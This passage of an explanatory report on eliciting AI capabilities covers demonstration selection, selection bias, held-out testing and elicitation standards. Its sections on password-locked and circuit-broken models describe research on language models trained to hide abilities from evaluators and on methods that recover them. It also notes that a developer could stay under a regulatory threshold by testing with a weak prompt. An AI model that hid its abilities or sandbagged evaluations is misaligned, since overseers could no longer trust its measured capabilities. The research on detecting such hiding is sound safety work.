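More recent evidence concerns how long a model may work on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* varied the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that agents could use. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tests by about 25%. In AISI's own suite of narrow cyber security tasks, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. No model completed one larger exercise, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, until the budget reached 30 million. AISI concludes that if performance is still rising when the test stops, the score is a lower bound. However, more compute did not help on HealthBench, a test of health-related answers, where every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget.

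The choice of ten examples may be a small part of eliciting a current agent's capabilities. An evaluator who selects them carefully but stops the agent after 1 million tokens could still miss much of what it can do. Demonstrations are likely to matter more in short question-and-answer tests, where the model has few other aids.

Company policies and the law attach consequences to these measurements. Apollo Research noted in 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all tied safety measures and deployment decisions to specific capabilities that evaluations were supposed to identify. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", assessed with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". It doesn't specify whether evaluators should use no demonstrations, random ones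 or selected ones. If a rule leaves this open, a developer could stay below a threshold by testing with a weak prompt.

### How research papers report elicitation

Readers can judge a negative result only if they know how the researchers tested the model, and most papers leave out much of that information. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers, nearly all published between 2022 and early 2026, that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other applied areas. They used a language model to extract the details from titles and abstracts, and from the 4,766 full texts they could get. These are the shares of full texts that reported each detail, excluding papers to which it did not apply.

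| Detail | Papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| All applicable model settings | 1.18% |

The figure for prompting strategy may include papers that said they used few-shot prompting but didn't list the demonstrations. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a smaller audit in which 49.1% of 159 medical papers in leading journals gave the exact prompt. Without the exact prompt, other researchers can't repeat the test with the same examples or check whether another set does better. Reporting is improving slowly, with the share of papers that gave all applicable settings rising from 0.60% in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026.

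The audit also found that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general, not only about the models tested. The median paper had tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. The gap was about 1.3 times the difference in measured capability between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This estimate partly depends on assuming that researchers ran their tests 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and named a model with a known capability score, the gap was about a third as large, but still clearly above zero.

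To illustrate how such choices can add up, Gringras and Salahshoor start from a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. They apply nine successive downgrades, such as removing reasoning or tools, and arrive at 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps rest on direct measurements from that test, and all three also involve switching to an older model, so the calculation is weak evidence of how much elicitation alone matters. They also did not repeat any paper's experiment with a better prompt, so the audit does not show how often better elicitation would have changed a conclusion.

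### Password-locked models

For an ordinary model, nobody knows the true value of A\*, so nobody can tell how much of it an elicitation method has reached. Greenblatt and colleagues got round this by hiding abilities themselves. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password:

1. They took a strong model and, for most tasks, trained it further to do the task as well as possible.
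2. They collected poor answers to the same kind of problem from a much weaker model.
3. They trained a new model to give strong answers when the password was present and weak answers when it was not.
4. They tried to recover the strong performance without using the password.

The model's accuracy with the password shows what it is capable of, and its accuracy without the password is what a naive evaluator would measure. The default password, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", appeared before and after the problem. The prompt contained a wrong password in 80% of the training cases with weak answers, so the model learned to ignore other odd phrases.

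The main experiments covered programming, competition mathematics, multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and explanations of mistakes in code. The strong models had about 7 billion parameters, and most of the weak answers came from a model with 1 billion. Greenblatt and colleagues concentrated on fine-tuning, so their "demonstrations" were training examples, not part of the prompt. On tasks with long answers, a single correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice task required a few hundred correct answers, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a worked solution. On the mathematics problems, examples from one topic or difficulty level also recovered performance on the others.

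Fine-tuning was less effective when the example solutions came from Llama 7B, a weaker model. It raised accuracy above Llama 7B's own level but often left it far below the accuracy with the password. This is a problem for safety tests of very capable models, since human experts may be unable to write good solutions to the problems that matter most. If evaluators can recognise a correct answer, they can instead reward the model for its own successes. Doing so recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes, but worked less well in mathematics, where the weak answers were so poor that there were few successes to reward.

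The experiments are much less informative about demonstrations in the prompt. The training prompts for the multiple-choice task already contained one correctly solved example, so the model learned to answer badly despite it. Fine-tuning usually restored the model's accuracy on that task, but few-shot prompting sometimes did not. Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to make their models resist clever prompts, and they describe the models as a poor fit for evaluating methods based on prompting.

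### The Elicitation Game

Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) directly compared prompting and fine-tuning in *The Elicitation Game*. They also tested activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. Some of their models had an ordinary password lock. They trained others with circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal processing behind a particular kind of output, to make the hidden ability harder to recover.

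The results differed by task. On multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, prompting recovered the actual ability of both kinds of model, although the circuit-broken ones were somewhat harder to unlock. Each prompting technique worked reasonably well, including few-shot demonstrations and prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the beginning of the model's answer. Combining techniques helped, but steering failed.

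Only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken models' ability to solve programming problems. One successful form, anti-refusal training, does not need correct solutions to the problems. An evaluator limited to the study's prompting techniques would have concluded that these models were poor programmers. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning whenever possible.

Multiple-choice questions were the easier case for prompting here but the harder case for fine-tuning in the 2024 experiments. This may be because long solutions give a model more to learn from in training, while a few examples in a prompt have to keep the model from returning to weak answers throughout a whole program. Neither study tested this directly.

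Researchers disagree about whether few-shot prompting can unlock a well-trained locked model. The team that built the 2024 mathematics model tried few-shot prompting and a very basic jailbreak on it, and neither improved its performance. They think the ordinary locked models of 2025 were much less firmly locked than theirs. The team had used wrong passwords in training, had probably trained for longer, and had taught their model to match the strong model's output probabilities as well as its answers. They also accept that mathematics may be easier to lock than programming or multiple-choice questions.

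The disagreement matters because a prompt's success against a locked model depends on the lock as well as the prompt. If the 2025 multiple-choice models had weak locks, their results overstate what demonstrations can do against a model whose ability is well hidden. The results are also an uncertain guide to ordinary failures, where nobody has hidden an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that their training made the hidden ability unusually easy to bring out, and that more natural failures might need far more examples.

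These studies still strongly support the lower-bound argument, because in each case the researchers knew that the ability was there and simple tests missed it. They support iterative selection less strongly, because both teams set out to compare broad kinds of elicitation rather than to measure whether selected demonstrations recover more than random ones.

### The limits of a high score

Accuracy with selected demonstrations is a better lower bound on a model's capability, but the model may still be capable of more. Suppose the search for demonstrations had raised the model's accuracy on the computer intrusion questions from 52% to only 58%, just under the 60% threshold. The developer would know that every prompt in the search fell short, but another prompt, a new tool or further training might still raise accuracy above the threshold. With a safety margin of five points, as METR's advice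 would allow, the developer would add the safeguards anyway. Developers have to use judgement to set the size of the margin, since nobody can calculate how much improvement remains.

The problem is worst for a model whose weights anyone can download. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* considers a developer who tries to imitate the most capable people likely to misuse a model. The developer cannot imitate the entire machine learning research community, whose methods may improve radically after the release. Redwood Research suggests forecasting and monitoring such improvements. AISI is similarly cautious about its own work, acknowledging in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it has "a long way to go" before it can claim to reach the ceiling that a well-motivated actor could achieve.

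A score obtained with ten solved examples may also poorly reflect ordinary use, because most people ask questions without supplying any examples. AISI recommends that prompts reflect the user of concern, so if that user is an inexperienced attacker, the prompt should show the same inexperience. Such a person may have no solved examples of an attack and no way to tell which ones would help. A well-funded group could have hundreds, and might also fine-tune the model. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain that AISI would ideally repeat the elicitation for each kind of user. In practice it runs the elicitation once, with every technique likely to help, and accepts this as a compromise.

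Success on a test may also not carry over to real work, whatever the prompt. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' code changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. The agents were therefore less useful than a simple reading of their scores would suggest. METR adds that more elicitation or human feedback might narrow this gap, so here too the result could be a lower bound on what the agents can do.

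In the original intrusion example, 68% is the relevant figure for deciding on safeguards against a determined user with good examples. The zero-shot score of 45% is probably the better guide for someone who just types in a question.

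## The case that selection inflates accuracy

In the invented intrusion example, the 68% was good evidence because it came from questions not used to choose the demonstrations. A score on the questions used for selection would have been partly luck. Critics of selection also object that, even with fresh test questions, choosing among prompts takes labelled questions, which act as training data that a description such as "ten-shot" leaves out.

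### The best of ten equal prompts

Suppose an evaluator has ten prompts with different demonstrations, and every one of them has a true accuracy of exactly 70%. The evaluator tests each prompt on its own batch of 100 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points, so one prompt may score 66% and another 74% by chance alone. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the centre. The best of the ten scores therefore averages about

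70 + 1.54 × 4.6 ≈ 77%

The winning prompt will still answer only about 70% of new questions correctly. The extra 7 points are selection bias.

The bias grows slowly with the number of prompts and shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. These are the expected excesses, in percentage points, when every prompt has a true accuracy of 70%.

| Questions per prompt | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
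|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| 400 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

Most evaluators score all their prompts on the same questions, which usually reduces the inflation. An easy or hard batch of questions shifts all ten scores together, so the inflation comes only from luck specific to each prompt. Two independent prompts with 70% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 58% of questions. If this share rises to 79%, the expected inflation falls from 7 points to about 5, and at 92% it falls to about 3. If all ten prompts succeeded and failed on exactly the same questions, their scores would be equal and there would be no inflation. However, sharing questions makes the inflation slightly worse when prompts have opposite strengths, so that one tends to succeed on the questions that another fails.

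*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports strong agreement of this kind among 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. The paper also proves that such similarity lets researchers test more models on the same data before the scores become misleading. Agreement may well be even higher between answers to different prompts for a single language model, since the model is the same.

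Real prompts also differ in quality, so the winner tends to be better than the average prompt as well as luckier. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a bell-curve model in which the real share of the winner's lead over the average is

s² / (s² + e²)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies and *e* is the standard error specific to each prompt. Li and colleagues measured a spread of about 2.3 points between sets of demonstrations. If all of that spread were real, the best of ten sets, each tested on its own 100 questions, would lead the average by about 8 points, and fewer than 2 of those points would be real. With 1,600 questions per set, the lead would shrink to about 4 points, but about 3 of them would be real. More questions therefore improve the choice of prompt as well as the estimate of its accuracy.

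*How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) reports that the selected prompt beat the average candidate by a median of 1.7 points on questions the search had never used. This is a real advantage, and about as large as one would expect from a small selection set.

### Inflation in actual searches

*SPLICE* (2026), a method that revises a prompt over many rounds, is an unusually clear example of this inflation. In one sentiment-classification experiment, the search raised the score on the questions used for selection from 54.0 to 59.9. The score on the test questions rose only from 56.2 to 56.3, so almost none of the improvement carried over.

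Hu and Tang studied how the number of selection questions affects the gap. They pre-registered their hypotheses and design. Small Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, and the program kept a rewrite if it scored better than the current version. With 16 selection questions, the final selection score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points, depending on the task and model. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

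Keeping whatever scores better can even make a prompt worse. Suppose a change truly lowers accuracy by 4 points and the evaluator measures its effect with a standard error of 4 points. The change will still look like an improvement about one time in six, and in those cases it will appear to add about 2 points on average. In some of Hu and Tang's runs, the first rewrite usually helped, but only 4% to 39% of later ones improved on the version they were meant to replace. When most changes are harmful, a longer search is more likely to accept at least one that scored better by chance.

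They found the same problem in GEPA, an optimiser that rewrites instructions after examining the model's failures. With 16 selection questions on TREC, the question-sorting task, the gain measured by GEPA's selection score was 38.8 points, but the held-out gain was 19.2. When GEPA started from a prompt it had already improved, the further gain measured by the selection score was 25 points, but the real gain was 1.6. These experiments chose among instructions, but the same statistics apply to choosing among sets of demonstrations.

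A large gap between selection and test scores can have causes other than selection bias. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) tested a simple search in which a model proposes prompts after seeing random examples and the program keeps the best one. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, GPT-4.1-mini with the chosen prompt scored 96.7% on the questions used for selection and 51.5% on the test. The reported budget implies about 20 to 30 candidate prompts and 19 to 30 selection questions. Luck in a search of that size would add roughly 17 to 24 points to a true accuracy near 50%, too little to explain the 45-point gap. The selection questions were probably easier than the test questions, or different in some other way.

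Chen also found that tripling the search budget on LiveBench-Math, a set of mathematics problems, raised the selection score but lowered held-out accuracy. This result comes from single runs, and on two other tasks a larger budget helped at least one of the two models. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) had similarly mixed results. In one search, the only edit accepted out of 20 raised the selection score from 0.620 to 0.776 but lowered the held-out score by 3.2 points. But on a mathematics benchmark, gains from both optimisers in the study carried over to the test.

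The bias can also be small. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions. They report that the winning prompt's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points too high, depending on the subject and the search method. But they compared it with a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, so these figures include some of the winner's real superiority. They also chose a winner on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, which is a better comparison. Choosing and scoring on the same questions gave a score only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this split did.

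Choosing the best model inflates its measured score, just as choosing the best prompt does. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the top score among 173 entries on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified was 0.9 points too high. This error is small for most purposes, but it would have exceeded 7 of the 13 increases in the leading score in 2025.

### The best of many guessers

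For multiple-choice questions, evaluators often ask whether a model beats chance, which is 50% when there are two options. Yauney and Mimno argue that this standard is too easy for a prompt selected for its accuracy, and that the best of *t* prompts should have to beat the best of *t* random guessers.

Suppose a guesser answers *n* questions and has probability *p* of getting each one right. The number of correct answers then follows a binomial distribution. Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets at most *k* right. The best of *t* independent guessers gets at most *k* right only if all of them do, which has probability F(k)^t. The probability that the best guesser gets exactly *k* right is therefore F(k)^t − F(k−1)^t. Multiplying each possible *k* by its probability, adding the results and dividing by *n* gives the expected accuracy of the best guesser:

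(1/n) × Σ k × [F(k)^t − F(k−1)^t], summed over k from 0 to n

The maximum random baseline is the expected highest accuracy among a given number of random guessers. With one guesser, it equals *p*, the ordinary random baseline. With ten guessers and 100 two-option questions, Yauney and Mimno report 57.5%, though the formula gives 57.7%.

By the same reasoning, a prompt that scored 60% would look impressive if it were the only one tested, but not if it were the best of 200. A single guesser has about a 3% chance of getting at least 60 of the 100 questions right. The best of ten guessers has a 25% chance, and the best of 200 almost always does.

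Yauney and Mimno applied the maximum random baseline to six models of about 7 billion parameters, which they had compressed to make the tasks harder. They tested the models on 16 tasks with one, two or four demonstrations, for a total of 288 experiments. In most experiments, they tried 200 random sets of demonstrations on at most 200 questions and kept the best score. That score beat ordinary chance in 255 experiments, but in 56 of those (22%) it did not beat the maximum random baseline. The share was 16% when they repeated the experiments without compressing the models.

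Four tasks, including identifying a film from a string of emoji and spotting formal fallacies, accounted for 44 of the 56 cases. The best prompts on many other tasks easily passed both standards. Yauney and Mimno also rechecked the results of Mizrahi and colleagues, who had tried ten instructions per task on generally stronger models, and found that only 3% to 6% of the results that beat chance failed the stricter standard. The stricter standard matters most when many prompts are tried, the evaluation set is small and the model is barely better than chance.

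They then checked whether it could predict performance on new questions. They selected prompts on 75% of each task's questions and tested them on the remaining 25%, repeating this for 100 splits.

| Standard that the selection score had to beat | Correct predictions overall | Prompts that passed and then beat chance on held-out questions | Prompts that beat chance on held-out questions and had passed |
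|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chance | 82% | 81% | 98% |
| Maximum random baseline | 79% | 92% | 79% |

Passing the stricter standard is more reliable evidence that a prompt is better than chance, but the standard also rejects more prompts that are. Overall, it makes slightly fewer correct predictions. It is still useful to an evaluator who doesn't want to use a scarce held-out test on a prompt that may be no better than guessing.

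The baseline cannot correct a score that is well above chance. If the ten equal prompts from the earlier example were used on two-option questions, the top score of 77% would easily beat the baseline of 57.7% but would still be 7 points too high. The baseline is also of little use for open-ended questions, where guessing almost never succeeds. It assumes that the guessers are independent, but a model's answers under different prompts usually resemble one another. This probably makes the baseline too strict, and Yauney and Mimno leave the problem to future work.

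### A held-out test used once

Defenders of selection reply that evaluators can avoid this inflation by reporting only the winner's score on a held-out test set, used once. The best of the ten equal prompts would still score about 77% on the selection questions, but it would average 70% on fresh ones because luck does not carry over. For the same reason, the test score for *SPLICE* was sound, even though its search had been responding to noise.

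*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains why selection and reporting need separate data even though the model's weights never change. The bias comes from comparing several options on the data used to report the result.

The test set must also not influence later decisions. If an evaluator sees a disappointing test result, tries the runner-up and reports the better of the two, they have used the test set for selection. Published work sometimes does this openly. For one group of experiments, Chen followed an earlier paper in taking the five prompts with the best training scores and reporting the highest test score among them. Chen notes that the resulting scores are optimistic, although the practice treats both methods being compared alike.

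When there are too few questions for a separate test set, the evaluator can choose the best prompt on one half of them and score it on the other, then swap the halves and repeat. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) averages the results over 200 such splits. The halves may produce different winning prompts, so the average describes the selection method more than any one prompt. Zhang and colleagues stress a related point: a held-out score describes one prompt, but someone who plans to rerun the search for each new model needs to know how well the search performs on average, which takes several complete runs to estimate.

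Removing the bias can still leave a score imprecise. In their 16-question experiments, Hu and Tang tested the first and last instructions on 64 questions that the search had not used. This removed the average exaggeration of the gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of that size can still hide a real improvement or suggest a false one. They estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

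Testing the selected prompt once on a large held-out set addresses the concern that its reported accuracy is luck. The comparison with random demonstrations could still be unfair, because selecting the prompt may have used far more labelled data than choosing demonstrations at random.

### True few-shot learning

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, argue that much work on few-shot prompting did not count all the labelled data it used. A researcher who chooses a five-shot prompt using 1,000 labelled questions has used 1,005 labelled examples. They call choosing prompts this way tuned few-shot learning, and say the results should be compared with those of a model trained on the same total amount of data. In true few-shot learning, the researcher makes every decision, including the choice of prompt, using only the few examples provided. Using settings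 tuned on other tasks does not qualify either, and they call it multi-distribution few-shot learning.

True few-shot learning allows selection by cross-validation. With five examples, a researcher can put four in the prompt, measure the probability the model gives to the correct answer for the fifth, and repeat until each example has been the question. The researcher then keeps the prompt with the best average result.

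Perez and colleagues tested how well cross-validation chooses prompt wordings for 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. They used nine models, from 82 million parameters up to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Each kind of question had about 12 candidate wordings, and they averaged results over all 120 orders of the five examples. They compared the accuracy of the wording that cross-validation chose with the average accuracy across wordings, which is what random choice would give, and with the accuracy of the wording that did best on held-out examples.

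On average, cross-validation did slightly better than random choice, closing 20% to 40% of the gap between the average and the best wording, but it still fell 5 to 7 points short of the best. For most of the models, it beat the average wording only about 56% of the time, and in about 27% of cases it lowered accuracy by around 13%. Raising the number of examples from 5 to as many as 40 did not clearly help, and neither did extra computation.

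The shortfall of 5 to 7 points is probably somewhat too large, because the researchers picked the best wording by its accuracy on the same held-out examples they used to score it, which introduced selection bias into that score. The experiment also varied the prompt's wording, not the choice of demonstrations, and its models are now old. But the weak result for cross-validation does not depend on the inflated comparison. Five examples, or even 40, gave too little information to pick a good prompt reliably.

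Earlier successes often relied on much more data than their descriptions suggested. Perez and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its developers reported "zero-shot" accuracy on the ImageNet collection after using its 1.28 million labelled training images to tune CLIP's prompts and category names. They credited prompt tuning with a 5% gain.

The authors recommend that researchers report every prompt they considered, count all the labelled examples behind any decision, and ideally run a single test. Fioravanti and colleagues' selected and random prompts each held ten demonstrations, but they required different numbers of labelled examples. For a model that rarely failed, finding the selected demonstrations could have taken some 200 labelled expressions, while the random demonstrations took only ten. This difference matters most when labels are expensive.

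The strength of this objection depends on the claim being made. It refutes the claim that a model learned a task from ten examples if researchers used hundreds of others to choose those ten. It is weaker for a safety test, because a score under any realistic prompt is a lower bound on the model's ability, and a determined attacker may have plenty of labelled data.

### Random search with an equal budget

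A single random set of demonstrations is a weak rival for the winner of a long search. Even if both face the same held-out test, the search had many attempts and the random set had one. To find out whether the iterative procedure itself helps, an evaluator can give random choice the same resources:

1. Fix the number of model calls and the labelled questions that each method may use.
2. Run the iterative method within those limits.
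3. Draw many sets of demonstrations at random from the same candidate pool, score them on the same selection set, and keep the best.
4. Test the two winners once on the same held-out questions.

Suppose random sets average 62% on the held-out test, the set chosen by random search scores 66%, and the iteratively selected set scores 67%. The iterative method beats the random average by 5 points, but 4 of those come from having many sets to choose from. Only the remaining point is evidence for the iterative procedure, and one run of each search would not establish so small a difference.

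Papers call a baseline "random" whether or not it uses model calls to choose demonstrations. *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (2024) selects four demonstrations from a pool of 50 using at most 100 calls to the model. Its "random" baseline picks four without making any calls. Its "uniform" baseline uses all the allowed calls, dividing them equally among the candidates and keeping the examples that work best on their own. A method has to beat the uniform baseline to show that it allocates calls well, because beating the random one shows only that using calls for selection helps.

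A larger budget can make up for a simpler method. Chen compared an optimiser that trains its prompt-writing model as it goes with a simpler version that only proposes prompts and keeps the best. On one group of tasks, the full method scored 48.7% after 30 passes through the data, and the simple version scored 44.3%. After 100 passes, the simple version reached 48.6%. The full method was not run for 100 passes, so it might have pulled ahead again. Comparing the two methods on unequal budgets could have favoured either one.

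Random search has for some time competed well with more complex ways of optimising prompts. *Strings from the Library of Babel* (2023) found that random strings of text between the question and the answer worked about as well as prompts from a more complex self-optimising method. In *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave several leading instruction-rewriting methods 32 evaluations each on the selection set. A random search over demonstrations, paired with the plain instruction "Let's think step by step", did better on average than these methods did without selected demonstrations. They held out 80% of the data for the final test, so selection bias does not explain the result.

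In the arithmetic experiment, giving random search an equal budget might change the result less than critics expect. With 200 model calls, it could test ten sets of demonstrations on 20 questions each. At 50% accuracy, the standard error of each score would be about 11 points, far more than the likely differences between the sets, so the top-scoring set would be little better than one drawn at random. The failure-driven loop does not need to score whole sets and may use a small budget more efficiently. But we cannot tell how the two methods would have compared without a random search for comparison and the size of the calibration set.

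### Copied answers and overlapping questions

Demonstrations contain answers, and a model can sometimes score points by repeating them. Wong, Tennyson and colleagues (2026) encountered this while building *CME-SpectrumBench*, a test of whether models can analyse measurements from physics experiments. Most of its 190 questions come with three solved examples, each with a large table of simulated measurements and the correct result. In early trials, some models repeated an example's answer instead of working out their own.

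Wong and colleagues made sure that the answers in the examples did not overlap with the answers to the test questions. This is especially important because their scoring rule gives partial credit for close answers. An answer that is off by a typical experimental error still gets half marks, so a number copied from an example could earn points without matching the right answer exactly.

When a task has only a few labels, the demonstrations cannot all have different answers. Early experiments with GPT-3 showed that models favour labels that are common in the prompt or appear near its end. If 70% of the reviews in a test are positive, a search might settle on demonstrations that push the model towards answering "positive", since that alone can bring accuracy close to 70%. A held-out test with the same mix of reviews would show the same gain, even though the model had become no better at telling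 positive reviews from negative ones. Reporting accuracy separately for positive and negative reviews would expose the problem.

Whole questions can overlap too. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test questions have near-duplicates in the candidate pool, and the model normally gets 60% of those 50 right. A rule that picks the most similar examples for each question would find the duplicates, and a model that copied their answers would gain 20 correct answers, or 2 percentage points. Four random examples from a large pool would rarely include the question's duplicate, so the similarity rule would look better than it is. A fixed set of ten demonstrations carries less risk because it can duplicate only a few of the test questions.

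Such overlaps occur in published data. While reproducing earlier work, Chen found and removed an overlap between training and test questions in one group of tasks. Hu and Tang used item numbers to keep their held-out questions out of the selection data, and for TREC they also compared the texts. Comparing texts is necessary because the same question can appear twice under different numbers. An evaluator who generates arithmetic expressions by program also needs this check, since the program will sometimes repeat a short expression.

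## When selection beats random choice

Even when selected demonstrations beat random ones in a fair test, with fresh questions and an equal budget for random search, the gain can be too small to justify the effort. Several studies since 2024 suggest this is the case for models that accept long prompts, and one from 2025 found that reasoning models did worse with demonstrations than without them. Other studies report that selection adds 2 to 10 points. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared selection with different alternatives, on different tasks, and with anywhere from 1 to 200 examples in the prompt.

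### Long prompts

*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) reports the broadest null result. It compared four selection rules with random choice on 18 datasets: six for translation, three for summarisation, four for reasoning and five for classification. The models were Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which accept prompts of a million tokens or more, and Llama 3.1 70B, which accepts 128,000. One rule took the examples most similar to each question, another took a set as varied as possible, a third ordered the examples from easy to hard, and the fourth used only hard examples. The random condition used the same randomly drawn set for every question, and the researchers ran each test 3 or 10 times.

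With 64 demonstrations in the prompt, the selection rules rarely beat random choice. Across four rules, three models and 18 datasets, selection was significantly better in 18 of 216 comparisons. Three newer methods did no better. One of them, Iterative Demonstration Selection, picks new examples for each question over several rounds, and its average score was within half a point of random choice on all four kinds of task.

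The researchers explain this by how much of a dataset the examples cover. They placed every example in a space where similar texts lie close together, and measured the region that each set of demonstrations spans. In almost all of the datasets, 64 examples covered more than 80% of the region that the full dataset spans. Two large sets therefore cover much the same material, however they are chosen. Choosing similar examples did help when the prompt contained only a few.

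Eighteen significant gains in 216 comparisons are still more than chance would usually produce. If selection never mattered, there would be about 5 to 11, depending on whether the test counted losses as well as gains. Thirteen of the 18 came from classification, where chance would produce about 3 at most. Varied sets did especially well there, with significant gains in 6 of 15 comparisons. Those tasks have many possible labels, and a random set may leave some out. The evidence against a benefit from selection is much stronger for translation and summarisation, where only 2 of 108 comparisons showed a significant gain.

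*Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the advantage of similar examples over random ones shrank as prompts grew. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash up to 200 demonstrations. On a task of sorting questions into 50 types, accuracy with similar examples hardly changed after the first 50, presumably because the most useful ones were already in the prompt. Accuracy with random examples kept rising up to 200. On three other datasets, random examples worked nearly as well as similar ones at 200 demonstrations.

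They also report that a large random set plus 20 examples similar to each question consistently beat a purely random prompt, so a little selection can still help in a long prompt. Keeping most of the prompt fixed also saves money compared with changing all of it for each question, because the software can process the fixed part once and reuse the result.

### Six algorithms on one small model

Selection does not always help in short prompts either. *Comparative Analysis of Demonstration Selection Algorithms for LLM In-Context Learning* (Shu and Du, 2024) tested six algorithms on Llama 3 8B, with 4 to 20 demonstrations and five datasets. Two algorithms scored below random choice on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, and on QNLI, which asks whether a passage contains the answer to a question. Shu and Du conclude that some algorithms struggle to beat random selection.

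The full results favour selection more than that conclusion suggests. Two algorithms that use a retriever, a separate model trained to find helpful examples, beat random choice in 39 of 40 settings. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the algorithms ran in different software and one of them restricted the model to valid answers. The cleanest comparison is between random examples and the most similar examples, since the same toolkit ran both. Similar examples scored higher in all 20 settings, by an average of 8.7 points.

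Much of that lead may come from answer format. QNLI has two possible answers, so guessing would produce about 50% accuracy. Random demonstrations produced about the same, 47% to 52%, but one of the weaker algorithms scored only 34% to 36%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model was giving invalid answers or that the software misread them. Similar examples may have fixed some of these failures without making the model better at reading passages, and a clearer instruction might have fixed them too.

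The more accurate algorithms were also slow. One took more than 3 seconds to choose ten examples for one question, and another took more than 5, not counting the time spent training them. Random choice took a few millionths of a second.

### Reasoning models that do worse with demonstrations

For some reasoning models, the best number of demonstrations may be zero. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Three were small Qwen3 models, and the other two, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. For each question, the researchers retrieved the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 and put them in the prompt with long, high-quality solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

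All five models did worse on both tests when given demonstrations. On AIME, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, one demonstration lowered accuracy by 1% to 5%, and three lowered it by 4% to 8%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the exact figures are uncertain, but such a consistent drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the harm to the model copying from demonstrations. In one case, a demonstration and a test question both involved arranging the digits 1 to 8. The demonstration was about finding the smallest difference between two four-digit numbers, and its solution split the digits into two groups that each summed to about 18. The test question was about divisibility by 22, but the model used the same split. In other cases, the model did not use a method in the demonstration that would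 have worked.

The experiment had no random arm, so these results do not show that random demonstrations would be as harmful. Every example was chosen because it resembled the test question, and that close resemblance seems to have encouraged the copying. Unrelated problems might do less harm, or just waste space in the prompt.

Wang and colleagues found that the same examples could also help if the model compared the demonstration with the test question, wrote down what carried over, and then solved the question using those notes but without the demonstration's solution. When the model also revised its own reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model's score on AIME rose from 50.0% to 60.0%. The extra computation could explain much of this gain, since a majority vote over 32 answers with no demonstrations scored 62.0%.

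### Choosing by the model's own reasoning

Copying can also mislead ordinary models. Qin and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question about which place would be hardest to dust. The four examples most similar to it were all about dust, and the answer to the last one was "most buildings", which was also a wrong option in the test question. GPT-3.5 chose that option, but answered correctly when given four random examples instead.

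Iterative Demonstration Selection tries to find examples that are relevant without being near-copies. It searches with the model's reasoning, not with the question:

1. The model answers the test question without demonstrations and writes out its reasoning.
2. A program finds the four training examples closest in meaning to that reasoning.
3. The model answers the question again with those examples in the prompt, and writes new reasoning.
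4. The program uses the new reasoning to find another four examples, and the cycle repeats.
5. After three rounds with demonstrations, the most common answer wins.

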